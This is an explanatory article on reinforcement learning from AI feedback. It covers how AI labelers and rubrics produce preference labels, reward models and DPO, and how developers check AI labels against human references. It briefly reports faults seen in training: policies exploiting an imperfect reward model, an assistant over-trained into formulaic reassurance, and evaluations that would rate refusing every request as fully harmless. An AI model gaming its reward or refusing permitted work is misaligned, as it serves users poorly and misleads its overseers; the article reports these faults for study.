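# Checking AI-Generated Labels in Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback

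## How AI labelers supply the feedback in RLAIF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on judgments of its responses by another model or a copy of itself. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train the model toward the kind people prefer. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect. In RLAIF, a language model makes some or all of these comparisons instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name, and the method has since become routine.

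Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with an AI proxy for that probability. The questions are then how closely the proxy follows human judgment and how its biases affect the model trained on it. Whether anyone can answer them in a given case depends a good deal on where the AI's judgments enter the training process and how much time passes before they take effect.

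### One pair, from prompt to trained policy

Suppose a developer has 200,000 preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses. The developer samples both responses from the policy, which is the model in training. One prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A recommends cold water, blotting and a mild detergent. Response B is longer and recommends hot water and bleach.

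The pair of responses goes to the labeler. Here, "labeler" means the AI model that judges the responses, along with its prompt, its settings and the code that turns its output into a label, because changing any of these can change the label. The prompt contains an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, the two responses, and a closing phrase to elicit an answer. The instruction may be a single line, a written principle, or a rubric, which lists the criteria a good response should meet.

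The simplest label is a hard choice, where the labeler writes "1" or "2" and the code records a winner. A probability keeps more information. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that their labeler assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to sum to one. If response A is shown first, and "1" has probability 0.60 and "2" has 0.15, with the rest on other continuations, then A gets 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Because the order of the responses can sway a labeler, they ran every pair again in reverse order and averaged the results. If A gets 0.64 on the second run, its label is 0.72. It is easy to make a mistake in the code that does this. For example, the harmlessness task asked for the *more harmful* response, so a "1" there counts against response 1.

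Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is often a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Nobody has told it what the right number is for the wine-stain answer; it has only comparisons to learn from. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B | x) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

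Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and A ≻ B means that the judge prefers A to B. The left side is the probability of that preference given the prompt, and r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where e is the base of the natural logarithm, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, A has a probability of one half of being preferred. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap of 0.8 gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred.

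Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. For a label of 0.72, the ideal gap is 0.94, and a wider gap increases the penalty. With a hard label favoring A, the penalty, −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so that pair alone sets no limit on the gap. In both cases, only differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward score isn't an absolute grade.

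The developer can now put the labels away. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. Its target is to maximize

E{r(x, y)} − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy π gives to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π₀, the policy as it stood before this stage, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that is free to go anywhere may settle on responses that the reward model overrates. The wine-stain pair itself never reaches the policy in this arrangement. It acts only through the small pull it had on the reward model, and that pull extends to prompts that have nothing to do with wine.

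### Three uses of a label, and when a person can still look at it

Training a reward model leaves the most room for inspection. All 200,000 labels are stored in a file before the model is fitted, so a person can open any pair, reread the two responses, and correct or remove the label before it has any effect. After fitting, nobody can pick a single label out of the reward model's weights, but the developer can still test the model on held-out human preferences before using it to train a policy.

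Other developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labeled pairs. The method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes the target above has a known form: its probability for a response is π₀(y | x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/τ), divided by a normalizing constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that again depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains, with β written for τ, is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

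−log σ( β { log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) } )

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred response A relative to B, compared with the starting policy. It is a classification loss, and the training involves no reinforcement learning, though Liu and colleagues still count direct training on AI labels as RLAIF. Reviewers can inspect the file of labels as before, but this is their last chance to catch an error before it affects the policy's behavior.

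Live scoring uses no stored file of labels. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler assigns to each, and the code rescales it to between −1 and 1. Training then immediately uses the rescaled score to update the policy.

Live scoring by rubric works on the same schedule with more parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attached a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria to every prompt and had an AI judge mark each criterion as met or not. The reward is

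r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

with cⱼ equal to 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. Take a short rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind. The weights add up to 3.9, and a response that misses only the important criterion earns 3.2 / 3.9, or 0.82. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so that the reward is simply the share of criteria passed.

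With live scoring, a person can read the rubric before the run, try the judge on sample responses, and review the logs afterwards if the developer keeps them. By then, training has already used every score. Live scoring also produces far more labels to check. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 responses to each. Judging each response once on 7 to 20 criteria would produce between 2.2 and 6.4 million separate verdicts. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This variant produced the best policies, but it gives a reviewer only a single number for each response instead of the list of verdicts behind a weighted sum.

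### Constitutional AI in 2022

Bai and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, wanted to train a helpful and harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful output. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A pretrained model was then trained on the rewritten answers. The process up to this point uses no preference labels.

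Bai and colleagues used AI labels in the second stage of training. The model trained in the first stage wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate language model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles for comparing responses. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The relative probabilities the labeler assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. These AI labels covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons. They trained one reward model on both sets, so AI supplied about 57 percent of the labels. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the labeler's prompt, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers evaluated the finished assistant.

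Probabilities worked much better as labels than hard choices did. When the labeler reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent, so even a nearly certain preference entered training as no more than 60 percent.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it appears, because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. Those who produced the human harmlessness labels were told only to pick the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers. Those in the final test were told to mark evasive answers down, so they judged the assistant trained on human labels by a different standard from the one it was trained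 on. The assistant trained on AI labels also developed faults when training went on too long, such as telling users in reply to most hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

### AI labels against human labels in 2023

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google made the missing direct comparison between human and AI labels. They used three tasks for which human preference labels already existed: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on a reward model fitted to the human labels and another on a reward model fitted to AI labels for the same data. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, then the largest model in that family, and the policies and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

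To measure the quality of the AI labels, the researchers rounded each one to a choice of one response and computed the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where that choice matched the human one. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. Random guessing would give an agreement rate of 50 percent.

| | Summarization | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, plain prompt | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
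| Agreement rate, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model from human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model from AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy from human labels | 73% wins | 64% wins | 76% harmless |
| Policy from AI labels | 71% wins | 63% wins | 88% harmless |

The wins are against a baseline trained on example answers but not on preferences. That baseline scored 64 percent on harmlessness. People did all the judging in the last two rows, and the reward models' accuracy is also measured against human preferences.

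No single prompting technique helped on all three tasks. For summarization, the best prompt described what makes a good summary and had the labeler reason before choosing. For helpfulness, reasoning helped only with the short instruction. For harmlessness, the best prompt had two worked examples and no reasoning. Worked examples lowered agreement on the other two tasks, and using eight of them cut agreement on summarization to 69.8 percent. Sampling 16 lines of reasoning and averaging the results also lowered agreement. Most of these differences are small. With samples of this size, the standard error of each figure is around 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two prompts is weak evidence that either is better.

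Labeler size had a much larger effect. On summarization, agreement fell from 78.0 percent with PaLM 2 Large to 73.8 percent with Small and 62.7 percent with Extra-Small.

Lee and colleagues compare their labeler's 78 percent agreement with human annotators to an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in the same dataset. The comparison probably makes the labeler look better than it is, because its score comes only from pairs on which the human annotator expressed high confidence, which are presumably the easier ones. In the invented batch of 200,000, an agreement rate of 78 percent would mean that 44,000 labels differ from a person's choice, and the rate alone doesn't show whether the labeler or the person was right in any of those cases.

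The policies trained on AI labels and on human labels performed about equally on two of the three tasks. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the AI-label policy 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which accounted for much of their apparent gain over it. After a statistical adjustment for length, their win rates on summarization dropped to 59 percent (AI labels) and 61 percent (human labels), which are still similar. The AI-label policy did clearly better on harmlessness, but raters only marked each response as harmless or harmful, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100 percent.

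The results suggest that a labeler's agreement rate is a poor predictor of how the trained policy will turn out. A higher rate did go with a better policy in one experiment, which compared two summarization policies that differed only in the labeler's prompt. The agreement rates were 76.1 and 78.0 percent, and people preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59 percent of the time. But the reward model behind that policy was the less accurate of the two, at 74.2 percent against 77.9. When Extra-Small did the labeling, with an agreement rate of 62.7 percent, the resulting policy beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the policy trained on the 76.1 percent labels. These last two figures may come from different rating sessions, so the comparison between them is weak evidence.

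Direct RLAIF also performed well. With Extra-Small rating responses during training, the summarization policy beat the baseline 74 percent of the time. It also won 60 percent of direct comparisons with the policy trained using a reward model that had learned from Extra-Small's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model copies the labeler imperfectly and becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it learned from the initial policy's responses. On this evidence, the most effective use of AI labels was also the one that leaves people the least chance to intervene. Combining AI labels with human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

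The clearest advantage of AI labels was cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI labeler. At those rates, labeling 200,000 pairs would cost $12,000 with AI and $134,000 with humans.

### Labelers and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Neither labeler resembles what developers use now. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that AI judges became dependable with GPT-4-class models. Developers have largely stopped reading off the probability of a single token and instead use judges that write out their reasoning before choosing. Several groups have released models built only for judging, but few documented training recipes use them. Lambert thinks most developers don't need one because the leading general models are already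 trained extensively for judging.

The criteria AI judges apply have changed more than the judges themselves. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorts methods by how much their criteria depend on the prompt. A 2022-style constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. Newer methods write a rubric for each prompt, and some revise the rubric or the judge during training. Of the 19 methods in the survey's main table, nine train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or an extension of it. GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others, which suits judges that score responses during training.

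Prompt-specific rubrics seem to be worth the effort of writing them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Training on only a 1-to-10 rating gave a score of 23.9 percent. Rubrics written by an AI model with access to a reference answer gave 35.9 percent, and rubrics written by humans gave 34.8 percent. Without the reference answer, AI-written rubrics gave 32.0 percent. Having the judge compare each response with the reference answer, without a rubric, gave nearly the same score, 31.7 percent, so much of the benefit comes from the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also both gave the rewards and graded the test, but a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions, which have a fixed right answer, is some evidence that the policy had not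 just learned to score well with one judge.

People still write the criteria in some systems. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on a set of 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, all curated by experts. The run used 81 of the prompts for validation and the rest for training, and the judging cost about $12 in total over 50 training steps. The number of validation prompts with responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. This result is for the best of ten checkpoints on that same validation set, and a second grading with a different judge was inconclusive.

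A fixed rubric can stop separating good responses from better ones as the policy improves, because more and more responses pass. *EvoRubrics* (2026) addresses this with a second model that learns to write new rubrics while the policy trains. As a result, a human reviewer who approved the criteria before the run has not seen the ones in use at the end.

### Who labels what now

Public information about how developers divide the work between people and AI is incomplete, and Lambert's chapter is the fullest account. For instruction data, the example answers from which a model learns to follow requests, developers now mostly use AI-written text, because strong models write better answers than most people can supply in bulk. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the scoring, while people build the tests and settle the correct answers. There is less agreement about preference labels. Academic studies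 repeatedly find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still pay for human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at 1 dollar or more and that of an AI label at less than 1 cent. A batch of 200,000 labels would therefore cost at least 200,000 dollars from humans and less than 2,000 dollars from an AI. He explains that people still buy human labels because, as a rule of thumb, they are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, which can affect the model in unintended ways. He acknowledges that no one has properly studied whether human data gives finer control over a finished product.

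Open recipes are easier to examine. The chip maker NVIDIA has combined human preference data from the contractor Scale AI with feedback from language models in its Nemotron models. UltraFeedback, the dataset that did most to popularize DPO, consists of AI feedback. Some research suggests sending the hard pairs to people and the rest to the AI labeler. Lambert, the first author of the report on one open recipe, Tülu 3, describes the practices of closed laboratories as opaque and gives no proportions of human to AI feedback for them. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and to expect to add human labels as the operation grows. Lee and colleagues, whose results did much to make the case for AI labels, would still take the judgments of trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

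## Setting the human standard for the check

Before checking AI labels against human ones, a developer has to decide what makes a label correct. A gold label is one that the developer treats as correct, and the reasons for doing so differ for preferences, written rules and facts. For example, a trained expert is a sensible judge of a medical label, but people don't need training to say which of two answers they would rather receive.

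In the earlier example of the wine-stained jumper, response B recommends hot water and bleach. If the label records which response users prefer, people's judgments define the target, so B is the gold label if most users prefer it, however bad the advice. If the label records whether B breaks a rule against advice that could damage property, the target is the rule as its writers intend it, and a reviewer's own opinion of the rule doesn't matter. If the label records whether bleach damages wool, the target is the truth, and human labels are only evidence of it. Bleach does damage wool, so even five reviewers who think otherwise are wrong.

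### Who should review

Preference labels should come from users, or from people like them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors had to infer from each prompt what its writer wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they could have been wrong. Such mistakes matter much more when a programmer has half-explained a bug than when someone asks how to clean a stained jumper.

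The people who wrote a rule are the best reviewers of whether content complies with it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators flagged death threats with no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures, because these looked harmful, without working through the decision steps in the written policy. More training would probably help, but policies change often and retraining every group of annotators is expensive, whereas an AI labeler reads the current text each time. Reference labels from ordinary raters can therefore be worse than the AI labels they are supposed to check. Policy authors don't have time to label thousands of items, but they can label a small set and admit only reviewers whose labels match theirs.

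Lay raters are the authority on which response they liked, but questions of fact call for subject experts, and so do some questions that look like matters of taste. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how well experts and lay raters agreed among themselves on whether AI responses to people in distress soothed, reframed or endorsed. The experts' agreement was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of lay raters reached 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a related statistic.

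Even a careful listener or reader makes mistakes about facts. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, one person checked the labels on 197 short clips. Three of the person's verdicts, which all seven labelers had contradicted, proved wrong on a second listen. The project keeps its corrections in a file and recalculates every later figure from it. However, this way of finding human errors misses any that the labelers share.

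Reusing the labels of an existing dataset doesn't avoid these decisions. When annotators relabeled prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5 percent received a different safe-or-harmful label. Training the same model on the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average score only from 0.800 to 0.811. The new labels were probably better, but by much less than you might expect from the number of changes.

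### Collecting the reference labels

Reviewers need written guidelines before they start. The guidelines should state the exact question, describe the user making the request, and work through some close cases, including how to treat length and refusals. Changing the guidelines midway changes the standard, as happened when Bai and colleagues changed their instructions on evasive answers. Each label should therefore include the guideline version the reviewer used.

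A trial round shows whether people read the guidelines the same way. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety experts independently labeled 50 samples and then discussed their differences until they agreed on a standard. *HarmThoughts* (2026) first tested 12 candidates on telling similar labels apart and kept the eight who scored above 60 percent. The annotators and researchers then went through their disagreements together and rewrote the definitions. Developers should calculate human agreement from the labels people gave before any such discussion, because talking until everyone agrees will raise the figure whether or not the labels improve.

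During the review, reviewers should see neither the AI label nor the labeler's reasoning. Otherwise a high agreement rate may only mean that the labeler persuaded them. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of failures of AI agents that operate computers, two people labeled 185 records of agents at work without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels or the name of the method behind each record. They chose exactly the same set of labels for 63.2 percent of the records. If they had seen the AI's labels, the agreement rate would probably have been higher but less useful.

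The software should also shuffle which response appears first, separately for each reviewer, and store the order, because people as well as AI labelers can favor a response for its position. At least two people should independently judge a subset of the pairs to measure how often reviewers agree. The remaining pairs can have one reviewer each.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements. A policy author can settle a dispute about a rule and should rewrite the clause that caused it. An expert can settle a factual dispute and should note the source. When reviewers disagree about preferences, the person settling the dispute may correct a misreading, such as thinking the user wanted to dye the jumper, but shouldn't overrule a reviewer's taste.

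Reviewers also need a way to say that they have no clear preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. A separate "cannot judge" option is useful for reviewers who lack the knowledge to choose. If reviewers mark 150 of 1,000 pairs as ties, the developer can calculate agreement on the other 850 but should also report the 150 ties. Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs, which makes the labeler look better.

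*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends an "unsure" option and a cheap test of whether a reviewer's answers are stable, which is to show some items twice. Each reviewer should get 15 to 20 repeats, making up 5 to 8 percent of their items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250. The test can catch careless reviewers, but not someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

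### When to keep the spread of opinions

A majority vote records "A" whether six of ten users prefer response A or all ten do. Recording the share instead gives a label of 0.6 when six prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 between the responses, less than half the gap of 0.94 for the labeler's 0.72. The labeler may therefore be overconfident, which a comparison with the majority vote would miss because both favor A. Ten people are too few to establish overconfidence on one pair, because the standard error of the share is about 15 percentage points, but the comparison becomes informative over many pairs.

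When reviewers disagree about a fact or a rule, however, at least one of them is wrong or the rule is unclear. The developer should find out which and store one answer.

Reviewers apply a rule when they judge harm against a written definition, but without one they give opinions, which can differ for good reasons. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement is information about people's values and that developers shouldn't average it away. Their measurements only partly support this. Raters' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent once combinations of traits were included, while the content of the prompts explained 27.3 percent.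 Much of the remaining variation could be noise or differences of opinion that the questionnaire didn't capture.

Ghafouri and colleagues show that some of the variation in human ratings is noise. In PluriHarms, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of comparisons between prompts with nearly the same meaning. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In another dataset, one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

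Their paper also claims that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but 11.3 percent is the better estimate unless their simulation left out some of the 150 prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, took a majority vote on whether the harm rating passed 50, and compared the results for different pools of raters. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 prompts, or 11.3 percent, while using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent.

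Even that figure is probably high for an ordinary batch, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts, so it may classify someone as inconsistent for carefully separating mild cases from serious ones. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so dropping the others would make the standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping them would produce a better reward model.

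A developer should keep the spread of labels when the question is about preferences or values, and when each person answers repeated items similarly and people understand the question in the same way. Storing every individual label, rather than only the majority, preserves the spread and lets the developer calculate a majority later.

### How often people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which hadn't taken the screening test and whose labels weren't used in training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. In earlier work on summarization, researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons.

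Newer figures vary with the task. *TaP* (2025) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cover general preference data, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares new human labels with an existing human-verified set. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers preferences between responses in dementia care. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a response committed a specific violation listed in a written rubric. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts annotated the work of AI research systems.

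| | People with people | AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 72.6%; 77.3% in the second group | – |
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | up to 90.3% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two measures | 81% and 76% | 75% and 63% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | kappa 0.52 | 81.3%, against the majority of three |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% |
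| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | 92.6% | 95.7% |

People agree more often on narrow questions with written criteria than on which response is better overall, but part of the difference is due to chance. Kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people choose between two responses and each picks either side half the time, they will agree on 50 percent of pairs by chance, so an agreement rate of 73 percent is a kappa of only 0.46. The kappa for *EUDAIMONIA* was 0.76.

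Averages also hide large differences between items. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people compare 23 pairs of responses, nearly all chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response as before in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that two people with identical tastes would still sometimes disagree.

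Repeated runs of an AI model agree far more often than human annotators do with each other. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) reported average agreement of 56 percent among crowdworkers and 79 percent among trained annotators, while two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91 to 97 percent of items, depending on a setting that controls randomness. Repeatability is an advantage in a labeler, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake in both runs.

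### The agreement ceiling

Human error limits how well even a perfect labeler can score. Suppose that each item has two possible labels and one of them is correct. A person is right with probability h, the labeler is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability ha, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − a). Two wrong answers always match because there is only one wrong answer to give. So

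agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

If people are right 85 percent of the time, two of them agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of items. A labeler that is right 90 percent of the time agrees with one person on 0.765 + 0.015 = 78 percent. A perfect labeler agrees with one person on only 85 percent, because it disagrees whenever the person is wrong.

At 78 percent agreement, the invented batch contains 44,000 disagreements. Under these assumptions, the person is wrong in 27,000 of them and the labeler in 17,000. The labeler makes another 3,000 errors that count as agreements because the person made them too.

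The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. Human agreement of 74.5 percent gives h = (1 + √(2 × 0.745 − 1)) / 2 = 0.85, and the labeler's accuracy is then (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.90. For a preference, the "right" answer can be the response a person would choose most often if asked repeatedly. If all pairs are equally hard and there are no ties, the same formula shows that people with 68 percent self-agreement choose their usual favorite 80 percent of the time. A labeler that always predicted the favorite would match a single answer 80 percent of the time, so a labeler's score can be higher than human agreement.

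When people are only slightly better than chance, good and bad labelers get similar scores on the check. If h is 0.6, a perfect labeler scores 60 percent and random guessing scores 50 percent. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that experts and non-experts can look alike when the reference labels are this uncertain.

Using a majority of three independent people raises the accuracy of the reference from 85 to 93.9 percent. It also makes it misleading to compare a labeler's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people. A labeler that is right 85 percent of the time, no better than a person, would agree with the majority on 80.7 percent of items, while two people agree on 74.5 percent. *What Users Cannot See* warns against this mistake. On one of the three qualities, its AI judges agreed with the average of two experts more closely than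 the experts agreed with each other, but that alone doesn't show that the AI judges were better.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. A confident tone may mislead both people and AI labelers, and some items are hard for everyone. For this reason, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes statistical models that estimate item difficulty as well as annotator reliability. If everyone gets the easy half of the items right, and people are right on 70 percent of the rest, average accuracy is still 85 percent, but two people now agree on 79 percent of items.

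To see how much shared errors matter, let w be the share of items that the person and the labeler both get wrong. They are both right on h + a − 1 + w of the items, so

agreement = h + a − 1 + 2w

With independent errors, w is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, and agreement is 78 percent as before. If the labeler makes only errors that the person also makes, w is 0.10 and agreement rises to 95 percent. If human accuracy is 85 percent and agreement is 78 percent, the labeler's accuracy could be anywhere from 63 percent, if it repeats all of the person's errors, to 93 percent, if it shares none of them.

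*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives accuracy bounds that don't require full independence. If one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, average human accuracy can be no higher than the square root of human agreement, or 86.3 percent for agreement of 74.5 percent. The labeler's agreement with the human reference is a lower bound on its accuracy, as long as the labeler corrects the reference's errors more often than it repeats them. A labeler whose lower bound exceeds the human upper bound is more accurate than the average person. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the labeler's agreement of 95.7 percent falls just short of the human upper bound of 96.2 percent, the square root of the 92.6 percent human agreement.

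Human agreement figures can't measure how many errors the person and the labeler share. Adjudicators should therefore check some of the items on which both agree, using better evidence than either had, such as a reference book or the author of the rule.

### Checking that human labels came from people

Shared errors are at their worst when the "human" label came from an AI. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) reported that contractors had lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had been dismissed or taken off projects for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination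 letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said that it bans the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* noted that OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the article. These anonymous accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

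If 20 percent of the reference labels were copies of the labeler's own answers, agreement in the example would rise from 78 to 82.4 percent, and the formula for independent errors would give the labeler's accuracy as 96 percent instead of 90. Careless reviewers lower agreement. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. If 20 percent of the reference labels were random, agreement would fall to 72.4 percent.

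A reference for checking an AI labeler has to be independent of it, so developers should record AI-assisted labels as a separate category. These labels aren't necessarily worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from an AI model guided by human-verified examples matched existing human labels 93 and 84 percent of the time on two measures, more often than labels from people labeling afresh without AI tools.

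According to the internal guidelines that Cox obtained, detection software is unreliable and reviewers may not use it. Reviewers are instead supposed to look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Most preference labels are a single click, which leaves no wording to examine. For these, a developer can include pairs that common AI models are known to get wrong and people usually get right. A reviewer who keeps making the models' mistakes deserves a closer look, though not automatic dismissal, since people can also make those mistakes without AI.

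Each reference label should come with a record that gives a code for the reviewer, the company that supplied them, the time they spent, the guidelines they followed and any tools they used. The developer should also ask some reviewers to explain their choices in a live conversation soon after the work. These steps don't prove that a person made the judgment, so for the most important labels the safest arrangement is a supervised session on a computer without access to AI tools. This is affordable because the reference set is far smaller than the batch.

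## Finding the labeler's systematic errors

A developer can find many of the labeler's errors before paying anyone to review the batch. The usual method is to change something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the order of the two responses, and see whether the label changes. This method is used to find systematic errors, which are tied to some feature of the responses, such as their length. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels because they are unrelated to the responses' content, but systematic errors remain, and a reward model can learn them as if they were preferences.

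Researchers described the main systematic errors as soon as they began using language models as judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that a response's position, its length and whether the judge had written it all affected the verdict, even though strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recounts that early studies found that swapping the order of the responses changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts. Research from around 2023 also attributed 20 to 40 percent of the variance in verdicts to style and length. The judges in those studies are now several generations old, and newer measurements differ widely between models and tasks.

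### Position

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that response order sways a labeler most when the two responses are close in quality. Presumably, their content then gives the labeler little reason to choose either one.

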